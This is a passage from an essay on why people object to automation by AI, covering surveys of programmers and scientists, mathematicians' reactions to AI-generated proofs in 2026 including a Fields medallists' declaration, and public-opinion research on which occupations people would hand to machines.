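The ratio (W + I + C + E) / (P × H) compares the expected time a job takes with AI to the time it takes without. W is the time a person takes to write the request, I the time the AI takes to answer, C the time needed to check the answer, and E the price of the AI expressed as working time. P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is how long the job would take without AI. A result above 1 means that the AI wastes time. In one example, a 45-minute job requires five minutes to write the request, one for the answer, five to check it and about a second for the price, so each attempt takes about 11 minutes. If the job needs two attempts, it takes about 22 minutes and the result is 0.49. If it needs five,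 it takes about 55 minutes, which is longer than doing it without AI.

He thought these numbers absurdly generous to AI, because people forget their failed attempts and underestimate how much checking they do. But the result depends on how often the AI succeeds, and it is 0.24 when the AI succeeds the first time. This is a performance-based objection, which opposes automating a job because the machine does it worse, so it weakens as the machine improves. His 2026 essay makes a principle-based objection, which applies however well the machine does the job.

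### What developers and scientists object to

Most programmers who answer surveys do not object to AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 62 per cent viewed AI tools favourably and 21.5 per cent unfavourably. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents answered that question, and Stack Overflow has an interest in the result because it sells its archive of answers for use in AI. Its claim that trust in AI's output rose from 31 to 87 per cent in a year is not worth much, because the 87 per cent includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks or only when they can easily check the answer. More respondents said they were unhappy at work (a third) than happy (22 per cent).

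The reasons people give for refusing AI come out more clearly in a survey of scientists who write programs for their research. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, received 868 usable responses in July and August 2025, almost all from American universities and mostly through mailing lists. They asked those who did not use AI for programming to explain why in their own words, and 210 did. An answer could contain several reasons, and these were the main ones:

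| Reason for not using AI | Answers (of 210) | Would a better program remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to build or keep own skill | 45 | No |
| Ethical concerns | 45 | Mostly not |
| Has little need of it | 42 | Probably not |
| Saves no time | 41 | Yes |
| Makes mistakes | 40 | Yes |
| Happy with existing tools | 21 | Perhaps |
| Enjoys writing code | 9 | No |

The complaints about time and mistakes are probably out of date, since very few of the scientists who used AI had a coding agent as their main tool. Reviewers now deal with part of the quality problem. Willison (2025) quoted a complaint about colleagues who submit generated code they have barely skimmed, leaving reviewers to find the unused functions and nonexistent libraries.

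The ethical concerns were mostly about the environment, which 25 people mentioned, and the conduct of AI companies, which 24 mentioned. One scientist called the training of AI "basically theft". These people can object to a company's use of electricity or of other people's work even if they have helped automate jobs themselves.

The worry about skill has some experimental support. O'Brien and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which researchers at Anthropic found that using an AI assistant "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". Anthropic sells one of the most popular coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. In *Writing is thinking, and programming is thinking too* (2026), the computer scientist Dominic Orchard, who isn't against AI in general, gives an explanation that goes beyond coding. He argues that people find out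 what they don't understand by writing it down, so they lose the chance to think when they hand over the writing.

Losing work to AI is not among the fifteen reasons that O'Brien and colleagues list, though a few people may have raised it under ethics. This is unsurprising, since these biologists and engineers program for their research and nobody is paying them for the code. Only nine said they enjoyed writing code, so grief like Lawson's may be largely confined to people who made programming their career.

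Fear about jobs is easier to find among those people. Willison (2024) quoted a prediction that programming would gradually change from a skilled trade to an unskilled one, with pay to match. The Midlands knitters complained of the same deskilling. In November 2026, *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026) reported a study in which junior developers feared for their long-term careers. Goedecke concedes that most of them have done nothing to forfeit the right to say so.

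## Mathematicians and the declaration of September 2026

Mathematicians had less time than programmers to get used to machines that could do their work. In July 2026, days before the field's main congress opened in Philadelphia, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial formulas have an inverse, with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. ChatGPT had just solved two other famous problems. In early August OpenAI announced ten major results, as Timothy Gowers noted in *Gowers's Weblog*. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and mathematicians had solved only one of the others. By mid-October OpenAI had published several hundred proofs. *Owning Mathematics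 When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) counts the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, among the results AI had proved by early December.

### The declaration

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint protest. Terence Tao posted the text on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026) and regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Tao had been one of the best-known optimists about AI in mathematics. A few months before the protest, he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video, which he now called "that infamous advertisement" (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, 2026).

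The medallists worry mainly about what happens after someone solves a problem. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new method. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks about it and simplifying it, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing to solve problems as a benchmark skip this work. The companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. The medallists also fear for the slow, personal training in which supervisors choose problems to develop their students' skills. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and write that a flood of answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas."

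The mathematicians do not oppose AI, and they accept that it could speed up genuine study. They ask for almost nothing specific, and end by saying that mathematicians, the companies and society must address the issues urgently. The screenwriters, by contrast, had a list of rules ready on the day they went on strike.

Other groups have taken more definite positions. On 29 September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a committee of senior mathematicians, responded to news that OpenAI was holding a large number of unpublished results. It asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and to help pay for the work of understanding what they release. The Association for Human Mathematics, launched in the same week as the declaration, asks its members not to publish AI-generated work. Some members give up AI in their research altogether, as many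 illustrators have.

The medallists do not cite jobs or pay among their reasons. A Fields Medallist is about as secure as an academic can be, and most professors are paid for teaching as well as research. Younger mathematicians have more to lose. Howlett writes in *The summer AI ate math* (2026) that any one of the summer's early results would, a few months before, have been enough to win a young mathematician a job leading to a permanent post. The British mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that a postdoctoral researcher he knows is thinking of leaving the field. The medallists call students and ideas their profession's most precious resource, but they do not discuss how those students will earn a living.

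### Is understanding really the goal?

Gowers, a Fields Medallist at Cambridge, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it, for reasons he gives in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). He begins with a story that supports the medallists. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes cannot add up to a third cube. He took the gaps between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61) and then the gaps between those (12, 18, 24), and saw that the second list went up by 6 each time. This got him no nearer a proof, but when a teacher later covered such sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

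He disagrees that understanding is the goal and problem-solving only the means. For some mathematicians, he says, the reverse is true, and they want to understand things so that they can solve problems. He does not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He also fears a bitter split in the profession. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him. He has also lost something to AI, since his research group was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have now succeeded without that knowledge.

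Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, did not sign the declaration. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he cares less about beauty than about solving hard problems before anyone else. A few hours after receiving the medal, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, where he has said he will work on safety. Allison (2026), in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*, quotes an unnamed professor who called this "a dick move".

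Critics on social media accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts by valuing understanding only once a machine began to prove theorems. Buzzard thinks the charge is unfair, though he admits that a few years ago many of his colleagues would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to the people who prove the hardest theorems. William Thurston made the case for understanding in a well-known essay of 1994, and experts have known for decades that they also learn something from the results that win prizes.

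Buzzard borrows an example from Peter Scholze, one of the 25 signatories. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation in two unknowns, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29 and explained it geometrically. The new curves of rank 30 and 31 came without an explanation. Anyone can check the solutions by arithmetic, but the equations give mathematicians no help in finding a curve of rank 32. "We didn't learn anything really", Scholze said.

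This is a performance-based objection, because a program that explained its curves would remove it. Scholze also has a principle-based objection, which no improvement in the software would answer. He told a panel in Heidelberg that he will not use AI and will "die on that hill". IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes his view that mathematics "can only thrive in a community of human mathematicians".

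*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI, gives two sharper replies. The first is by Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that departments count papers, and he finds it strange that a profession that rewarded output for decades now complains that machines are very good at producing it. He also thinks it naive to be surprised that companies have commercial aims. His first criticism is more damaging, because mathematicians sincerely believed in understanding but kept hiring people by their lists of theorems, and AI has made those lists worthless.

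In the second reply, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Mathematicians already rely on arguments that no individual has fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. They also routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Nguyen calls understanding a luxury. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity and now takes a satellite receiver, with nobody mourning the old methods.

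Nguyen is right that understanding has long been shared, but at least one person understood each part of the classification, and a machine may produce a proof that no one has understood. The longitude comparison also relies on a disputed point, that the calculation matters only for its result. This was true for sailors, who wanted to know where they were and found the calculation a nuisance, but the medallists say that in mathematics the calculation was much of the point.

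### Two economists' advice

Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, disputes the medallists' claim in the declaration that whether AI helps or harms the field depends largely on the people who control the technology. He thinks it depends more on how well mathematicians adapt. He argues that if filling gaps in human understanding is so important, they can reward the people who do it with pay, status and promotion, even where a machine proved the theorem first. He expects funding for mathematics to rise. He also expects AI to write better columns than he does, and finds it disturbing that it may make his own way of thinking less valuable.

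Within a week, the mathematician Grant Sanderson (2026) proposed in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* that universities give novel and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that new proofs used to earn. This credit would be harder to assign, because a proof is right or wrong and somebody found it first, while two professors can easily disagree about which explanation is more illuminating. Cowen also asks whether AI might learn to produce and teach understanding too. If it does, explaining theorems will be no safer a job than proving them. Mathematicians also depend largely on money from governments and universities, which may care more about theorems than explanations.

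The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares the medallists' worry to the loss of browsing in libraries, where people looking for one book used to find a better one beside it. He takes the worry seriously but is puzzled by it. He points out that mathematicians chose to offer $1 million for the solution to each Millennium problem rather than pay people to work on it. Nobody published a lament when Grigori Perelman solved the first one in 2002, he says, even though Perelman was a recluse and much harder to reach than OpenAI. He adds that people who find the work itself beneficial can still work on solved problems.

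Perelman is a poor example for Gans's purpose. Other mathematicians spent several years checking, filling in and teaching his terse papers, which is the process the medallists want to protect. He also removed one goal that others could work toward, while OpenAI published hundreds of proofs in a few months.

Gans's last point is better, and Gowers's childhood story supports it, since the young Gowers did not know that Euler had settled the case of cubes over 200 years before. Buzzard describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a research step until ChatGPT did it at the first attempt, and who then wondered what the point of it all was. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, writes in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he can enjoy finding an idea that others already know, but that there is "an additional happiness" when it seems to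 be new. People can still enjoy finding known ideas, but AI is taking away the pleasure of finding new ones, which professional mathematicians arranged their careers around.

### Grief

Derek Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, cried after OpenAI's October release and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research", Duminil-Copin said. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who also wept, explained his feelings to Thompson by citing a letter in which Archimedes told a fellow mathematician that later people would find theorems he had not. Strogatz has always felt that the letter was addressed to people like him. Thompson concludes that the mathematicians are mourning a conversation across the centuries, although he allows that some also have bruised egos and regret wasted years.

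Programmers who grieved over AI mostly missed the pleasure of writing code by hand, though one missed a colleague. Strogatz's loss is closer to that programmer's. It is strange in one respect, because people can still read Archimedes and add to his work after a machine publishes a proof. Strogatz has lost the expectation that the next discoverer will be a person, which gave him his place in the line of mathematicians.

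Buzzard sorts his colleagues by the stages of grief, placing the Association for Human Mathematics under denial, the advisory group under bargaining, and a specialist in fluids who found the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing" under depression. He says that many of them would object that they are not grieving, and the objection has some merit. Scholze, for example, declines to use the machines but does not deny what they can do. Buzzard himself wakes up excited about the future of his field, and his scheme makes it hard to disagree with him without seeming to be on the way to agreement.

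Not all mathematicians responded with grief. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) finds the tone of the community's responses on blogs "generally positive and encouraging", though he wrote that days before Duminil-Copin's tears. Miek Messerschmidt, who teaches in Johannesburg, gave Claude a problem that had stumped him and got an answer within 30 minutes. He told Allison that he felt relieved to be out of a dead end, and also disconcerted.

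Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, recalls fellow students who could follow new ideas, but much more slowly than the best in the class. Nearly all of them gave up on research and found something else to do. He writes that everyone in the profession will now learn what it is like to be unable to keep up, and he calls it a time for humility. Most of the people now grieving made their careers in a system that routinely shed its slower students, and few grieved for those students.

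### How far the Luddite comparison fits

Mathematicians have heard "Luddite" used as an insult. Michael Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner quotes a developer named Han, who wants to use AI to formalise all of mathematics, on the "fear and Ludditivism" of mathematicians who had not applauded him. Strogatz told Thompson that people deride him and his colleagues as "guild protectors" and tell them to suck it up, as other trades have had to.

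Singh (2026), in *Mathematicians and Luddites*, means the comparison more kindly. He argues that cloth is the raw material of weaving, proofs are the raw material of mathematics, and machines have made both easy to produce. After cloth became cheap, a few people prospered as fashion designers while most of the old jobs disappeared. He expects leading mathematicians to prosper for a while too, because hardly anyone else can read what the machines produce, and then to lose that advantage. Braverman hopes for a role a little like the fashion designer's, in which mathematicians decide which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. Singh tells mathematicians that they should be angry, because they had a good position "with respect to status and salary" and the scarcity that supported it is disappearing.

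Singh first calls the Luddites skilled weavers, which few of them were, but later describes the knitters and croppers accurately. He is less careful about the mathematicians. He says he won't look up their recent declaration, and remembers it as a demand that machines stay out of their work. That fits the Association for Human Mathematics better than the medallists, who expect to use AI. He also says the mathematicians are motivated by income, which they did not mention. That may be true of the postdoctoral researchers, but it is doubtful for Duminil-Copin, who will remain a professor.

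The medallists have more in common with the Midlands knitters than with the croppers. The knitters used frames every day and complained that hosiers were ruining the trade's name by using untrained workers, or colts, to make bad stockings. The medallists complain of proofs that appear without a decent write-up. Some of these proofs also come from people outside the profession. Shanmu Jin, a hospital doctor in training in China, used ChatGPT to settle Crouzeix's conjecture, which professionals had failed to do for decades. But a cut-up stocking lost its shape, whereas a proof that a computer has checked line by line is sound even if it is badly written. The mathematicians, unlike the knitters, can therefore claim that the product is worse only if the buyer wanted an explanation.

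Among the mathematicians, Marco Gualtieri comes closest to the Luddites as their present-day defenders describe them. In *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026), a letter dated 22 August, before the declaration, he calls AI a remarkable new tool that could begin an era of expansion, but he objects to who owns it. He accuses the big American companies of trying to privatise all scientific inquiry and sell it back by subscription, and he wants governments to break up, regulate or partly nationalise them. He also wants open models, open training data and computing power outside private hands. He thinks students can cope with the tool perfectly well. His position is almost exactly Merchant's, and unlike the medallists, he proposes remedies.

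The mathematicians have acted like the petitioners of the years before 1811. They have broken nothing, and they have better access to newspapers than the weavers had, since Le Monde printed the declaration on the day it came out. Like illustrators, they also face a machine trained on their own published work.

### Could a weaver say the same?

The case for human understanding starts from the claim that people do mathematics in order to understand it. Until recently, hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without understanding something new, so it was safe to reward proofs. Now a program can supply a proof without anyone understanding anything new, so a proof by itself is worth less than it was. If automated proofs take away people's reasons to work on problems, people may understand less than they would have without the programs. Benjamin Collas (2026) states the first claim in its strongest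 form in an August essay, where he writes that theorems were "always the residue of the work, not its product".

The first step is not true of every mathematician, as Gowers and Tsimerman show, or of everyone who uses mathematics. An engineer who needs to know whether a bridge will sway wants the answer. Denys Dutykh (2026), in *Applied mathematics has met the machine before*, writes that applied mathematicians worry less than pure ones because practical problems drive their work, and he expects AI to make them better at it.

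Even if the step is true of pure mathematics, a cabinetmaker can make a very similar claim. He knows that a board swells across the grain in damp weather, and which joint lets it move without splitting. He learned this through years of making things, and he teaches it to apprentices. A factory can make chipboard cupboards without anyone knowing it. The medallists write that in many fields years of training have yielded more than "a final answer or product", because people also came to understand the work. A cabinetmaker or a cropper could say the same of his own trade.

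If understanding is valuable because it is good for the person who has it, the cabinetmaker's claim is as strong as the mathematician's. In one way it is more urgent, because a mathematician in 2126 could recover a neglected theory from the library, but much of a cropper's knowledge is manual skill, which is lost when the last cropper dies.

The two kinds of work differ in what the customer gets. A cupboard holds plates whether or not anybody understands wood. But if mathematicians produce understanding in people's heads, a machine cannot deliver it unless people do some thinking, just as nobody gets fit by watching a machine lift weights. On this view, machines can supply everything the cropper produced but only part of what the mathematician does. This gives mathematicians a good reason to carry on, but it is less useful as a complaint, because it implies that the machine has not taken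 the most important part of their work.

It also leaves open who should pay. If only a few hundred specialists understand a theorem, a taxpayer may see little difference between their satisfaction and the cabinetmaker's. The medallists' best answer is that some mathematical ideas become, after decades or centuries, tools that the whole population uses and understands, whereas people who buy cupboards never learn joinery. This is a sound reason to pay people to understand mathematics that machines have proved, but it weakens if AI can produce finished tools for engineers without mathematicians. The only remaining reason would then be the value of understanding for its own sake, which gives weavers and mathematicians an equal claim to be paid.

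The two cases also differ in how much the workers' demands would harm other people. The croppers wanted to keep out a machine that made cloth cheaper, which would have meant higher prices for people who needed coats. Slower and better-explained proofs would do much less harm, because leaving a conjecture in pure mathematics open for another year doesn't deprive anyone of a necessity like clothing. This makes the medallists' wishes easier to grant than the croppers' were, even if the medallists are no more deserving. The advisory group's request that companies stop testing hard problems on private models might do more harm, if some of the delayed results turned out to have practical uses.

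Mathematicians have not always extended the argument to people below them. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony organised the production of a huge set of mathematical tables in France. A few people chose the methods, a second group turned these into instructions, and a large number of workers did only arithmetic. Singh notes that in 1832 Charles Babbage compared the scheme to a cotton mill. Workers called computers went on doing sums by hand until electronic machines took over in the twentieth century, by which time few mathematicians thought of arithmetic as their real work. Dutykh recalls, as an encouraging precedent, that human computers moved up to designing algorithms, and some of them did. A human computer who was proud of her speed and accuracy, and felt that handling so many numbers had helped her understand them better, could have argued much as the medallists do, and would probably have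 received the answer that Nguyen now gives them.

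## How the public judges the automation of different occupations

Most people with an opinion about screenwriters, dockworkers or mathematicians have never done these jobs. The disputes reveal little about how the public judges automation, because pay, personalities and timing also affected each one. Researchers have therefore asked people more directly. Some ask large samples which jobs a machine should do, and others describe the same layoffs to different people with one detail changed.

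### Which jobs people would hand over

For *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar presentation by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), describes the survey method. Each person rated ten randomly chosen occupations, shown with their official titles and standard descriptions. Participants were first asked whether AI with its "current capabilities" should help workers with the core tasks of the job, and whether it should do those tasks entirely. They then answered the same questions about an imagined AI that outperformed people at the core tasks for much less money.

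Friis and Riley found majority support for fully automating 30 per cent of occupations (about 280) with current AI, and 58 per cent (about 550) with better and cheaper AI. Support for augmentation barely depended on how good the AI was. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Chinese university's copy of a Harvard Business School article, puts it at 94 per cent for current AI and nearly 96 per cent for the better kind.

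Friis and Riley conclude that "most resistance is contingent on perceived capability", in a passage quoted in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The rise in support from 30 to 58 per cent is large, but the survey design probably contributed to it. The same people answered both questions one after the other, and the second described the machine as now better and cheaper, which encouraged them to change their answers. Even so, support for replacing clergy stayed low.

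The totals are also more reliable than the result for any one job. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation, so a job could pass with 13 people in favour and fail with 12. Friis and Riley's margins of error (27 to 33 per cent for current AI, 55 to 62 for better AI) seem to allow for the number of occupations but not for how few people judged each one.

Friis and Riley used a scale of moral repugnance to identify objections that no improvement in AI would remove. Economists and sociologists use "repugnance" for the feeling that keeps some transactions, such as the sale of human organs, off the market even when buyers and sellers would agree to them. Participants responded to seven statements, and Downes and colleagues report that one was about feeling betrayed on learning that the job involved AI. Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. They called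 an occupation morally repugnant to automate if the score's whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay above the midpoint of 4. Only 12 per cent of occupations, or about 110, met this test.

Full automation lacked majority support in about 42 per cent of occupations, even when the AI was better and cheaper. If these include all the occupations whose automation people found repugnant, as seems likely, then in roughly 280 occupations most people would not support full automation even under those conditions, but did not, on average, think it inherently wrong. SUFE gives nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers as examples of jobs where technical progress alone did not persuade people to support automation.

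Some of these people may not have believed that the machine would be superior. Others may have thought that bakers need the wages, which is an objection of principle because a better oven robot would only make the loss of wages worse. The statements that Downes and colleagues quote from the scale concern whether AI belongs in the job, not what happens to the person who had it. A participant could therefore object to the loss of a livelihood, as the croppers did, and still get a low repugnance score.

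### Care, judgement and human presence

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the working paper, lists scores for ten occupations, five high and five low. The last column is a rough classification added here for comparison.

| Occupation | Repugnance (1 to 7) | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Mental, with people |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Hands-on care |
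| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Mental, with people |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Mental, deciding cases |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Physical |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 | Mental |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 | Routine desk work |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 | Mental |
| Search marketing strategists | 2.31 | Mental |
| File clerks | 2.17 | Routine desk work |

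The public does not give mental work special protection from automation. Biostatisticians score next to switchboard operators, and all five low-scoring occupations are desk jobs. Judges and biostatisticians both need years of education and weigh evidence under strict rules, but their scores are three points apart on a 1-to-7 scale. Childcare workers, who need far less formal education than either, score just below the clergy.

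Other jobs confirm that the public accepts automation in some manual and mental jobs and objects to it in others. Friis and Riley place cashiers and conveyor operators in the latent zone, where the public would accept automation but the machines are not yet good enough. School psychologists and fraud examiners are in a "moral friction" zone, where AI is capable but people object to it. Funeral directors and artists are among the 12 per cent of occupations whose automation the public finds repugnant.

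Harvard Business School's AI Institute describes the protected jobs as sharing caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership. This description fits childminders and priests, but it only partly fits judges and doesn't fit fraud examiners. Judges and fraud examiners both decide whether somebody has done wrong, and people may want a human being to answer for that decision. Athletes need another explanation. Spectators watch a sprint to see how fast people can run, so a faster machine offers them nothing.

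Mathematicians similarly argue that a proof matters because people come to understand something by finding it. The low score for biostatisticians suggests that this argument has not reached the public, although most people want the right answer from a medical trial and don't mind how a biostatistician gets it.

The survey result for artists may offer illustrators only limited comfort, because what people buy may not match what they tell surveys. Customers of the stock-image marketplace bought AI pictures in large numbers even though the site labelled them. Respondents who think a machine should not replace artists may also have painters in mind rather than the people who draw a bank's leaflets.

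The evidence on skilled manual trades is thinner. The manual workers among these examples are mostly childminders and other care workers, conveyor operators and cashiers. Bakers are the only traditional craft workers, and they are in the undecided middle. The survey is strong evidence that people don't oppose automating a job just because it is mental work, but weaker evidence about how they would judge replacing a welder or a cabinetmaker.

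Friis and Riley found that the occupations whose automation the public resists tend to pay more, and that they employ disproportionately many white workers and women. They warn that this resistance could deepen economic and racial inequality while somewhat reducing inequality between men and women. This can happen without anyone intending to favour the well-paid. If people want a human judge or therapist but don't care who files documents, their preferences will protect some high incomes and expose some low ones. Critics who accuse the educated of a double standard are usually talking about motives, whereas this finding concerns results. Childcare is an exception to the pattern, because the public resists automating it even though it is badly paid.

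Friis and Riley did not ask people whether they would accept the automation of their own occupation. Some respondents may well have accepted the automation of other people's jobs, as a biostatistician might for file clerks or a file clerk for biostatisticians. Riley told SUFE's source that it is easy to be relaxed about a thought experiment and that people may be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening".

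### When a doubt about performance looks like a principle

The two kinds of objection are less distinct than they appear in the survey. Participants who rate therapists must imagine AI that outperforms human therapists. A participant who thinks a therapist's job is partly to be a fellow human being who listens can't do this, because on her view a machine that outperformed therapists would have to be a person. She will reject automating the job however the question describes the machine, so her score will look like an objection on principle, even though she believes the machine would do the job worse.

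A larger international study gives this reading some support. According to the Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, Mengchen Dong and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, caregivers, religious leaders and journalists. Participants rated how much each job needed eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and imagination, how far AI could reproduce those traits, and how much they feared AI in the job. They feared AI most where they saw the widest gap between what the job needed and what AI could supply.

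If that is why people fear AI judges, the fear is performance-based and should shrink if people come to believe that AI can be fair. Dong's team recommend algorithms designed to make judgements fairer and campaigns that explain to the public how such systems work. However, a correlation between fear and perceived shortcomings could also arise because the fear leads people to see shortcomings. Someone who finds the idea of a robot priest obscene, for example, would probably rate it low on warmth.

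AI judges frightened people most in nearly every country, and AI journalists least. The researchers think this is because readers can decide what to make of an article, while a defendant has no such choice about a verdict. Both are knowledge jobs, so the distinction between manual and mental work again does not explain the difference. The explanation also implies that people answer by imagining themselves as the patient, the defendant or the reader, not as the worker. Their concern will do little for a journalist who loses her job to a program that readers don't fear, and it would have done nothing for a stocking knitter.

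Average fear differed a good deal between countries. It was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. Friis and Riley's frontier is based on the views of Americans, who are more nervous about AI than most, and Japanese respondents might have put fewer jobs behind it.

### Opponents who would not change their minds

In four studies, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked whether people oppose AI out of moral conviction, as they would oppose cruelty, or because of a practical judgement about its benefits and drawbacks. As the title of their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests, they found evidence of moral conviction.

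The researchers first analysed press headlines, 69,890 of them from 2018 to 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a blog post that reprints a summary of the research. They measured how much moral language the headlines about AI contained and compared it with the language about genetically modified crops and vaccines, two technologies with a long history of moral opposition. AI scored at least as high as either. The sharpest rise came within weeks of the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

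That was also when journalists first encountered a program that could write headlines. They may have treated a threat to their own work as a moral issue, as the double-standard charge implies, but AI had also suddenly appeared in schools, in law firms and on phones, so there was more to argue about. A fair test would need a similar count of headlines about industrial robots in the 1990s and 2000s.

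The next studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share of participants who opposed a use ranged from 6 to 44 per cent. Most of these opponents said they would still object if the AI proved safe and beneficial. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity and treat it as a mark of moral conviction. If "most" means more than half, at least 22 in every 100 adults would object to the least popular use regardless of its results, and at least 3 in every 100 would object to the most popular.

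This result is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that opposition to most automation fades when the machine improves, because Friis and Riley count occupations and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues count opponents. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people oppose automating a clerk's job, and 25 of them change their minds when told that the machine is better and cheaper. Support rises from 40 to 65, so the job now counts as one the public would automate, even though 35 of the 60 original opponents still object.

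People's moral convictions about AI also seem to affect their behaviour. In two follow-ups, one after 75 days and the other after 573, participants did a task in which using AI would be to their advantage. People whose earlier moral opposition was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who objects more than five people in six) used AI 42 per cent less. Since the survey came first, people can't have invented the moral objection to excuse their behaviour, though an older dislike of computers might have caused both the objection and the lower use.

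People who opposed one use of AI tended to oppose the others too. Statistically, a single general attitude fit the answers better than separate judgements about the risks and benefits of each use. Yet when asked to explain themselves, opponents mostly gave practical reasons. The researchers conclude that opposition begins as a feeling and the reasons come afterwards.

People who would oppose automation even if it were safe and beneficial have not necessarily failed to think about it. Most people who oppose child labour would also give the same answer if told that it was safe and beneficial, and nobody takes this as a sign of thoughtlessness. An illustrator who objects that a company trained its program on her drawings without asking has a reason, and a study proving the program useful does not answer it, because "safe and beneficial" leaves out consent and who gets the benefit. The criticism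 is fairer when people say that accuracy is their concern but keep the same opinion when accuracy improves. They have given a performance-based reason for a principle-based objection, so a company that spends money on accuracy will not win them over.

Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's supervisor, writes in his introduction to her *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that she accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable and then asks whether it is, given what we know about AI. He also stresses that the people who moralise about AI are a minority, however loud.

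The researchers asked about art and legal tools, which compete with knowledge workers, and self-driving cars, which compete with drivers. But the questions were about uses of AI, not the people who would lose work to them, and someone may oppose a self-driving car because it might crash. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether people would moralise the displacement of a driver as readily as that of an illustrator. The single attitude underlying the answers suggests that many opponents are reacting to AI itself and would object to it in any job. If so, some of the moral objection to automating the work of illustrators and screenwriters is to the use of AI rather than to the kind of worker affected, and people might object to an AI-operated crane for the same reason.

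### Who or what takes the job

People judge a worker's displacement differently depending on whether the job goes to a robot, a younger colleague or a factory abroad, even though the worker loses the job in every case.

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni asked almost 2,000 people in North America and Europe to imagine a company replacing employees with either new staff or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67 per cent preferred human replacements when they imagined others losing their jobs, but only 40 per cent did when they imagined losing their own. The researchers also measured how sad, angry or frustrated participants felt, and found that robots upset them more when other people were losing jobs and less when they were losing their own.

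*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019) attributes the reversal to self-esteem. A firm that replaces you with another person has compared the two of you and preferred the other, while being replaced by a robot invites no such comparison. Participants still saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future. That fear is sensible, because another firm may still hire someone who lost out to a colleague, but not someone whose trade has gone to machines.

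Outsiders who protest on workers' behalf object most to replacement by machines, even though it hurts a worker's pride less than replacement by another person. They are right, however, that it does more damage to her prospects. The finding also fits the Midlands knitters, who were furious at the "colts", workers without a full apprenticeship, for operating the kind of frames the knitters had used all their lives.

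The finding may not hold for the newest machines. The study dates from 2019, when "robot" usually meant a mechanical arm in a warehouse, and few packers compared themselves with one. Mathematicians who wept when a program solved their problems do seem to have compared themselves with it and judged themselves worse.

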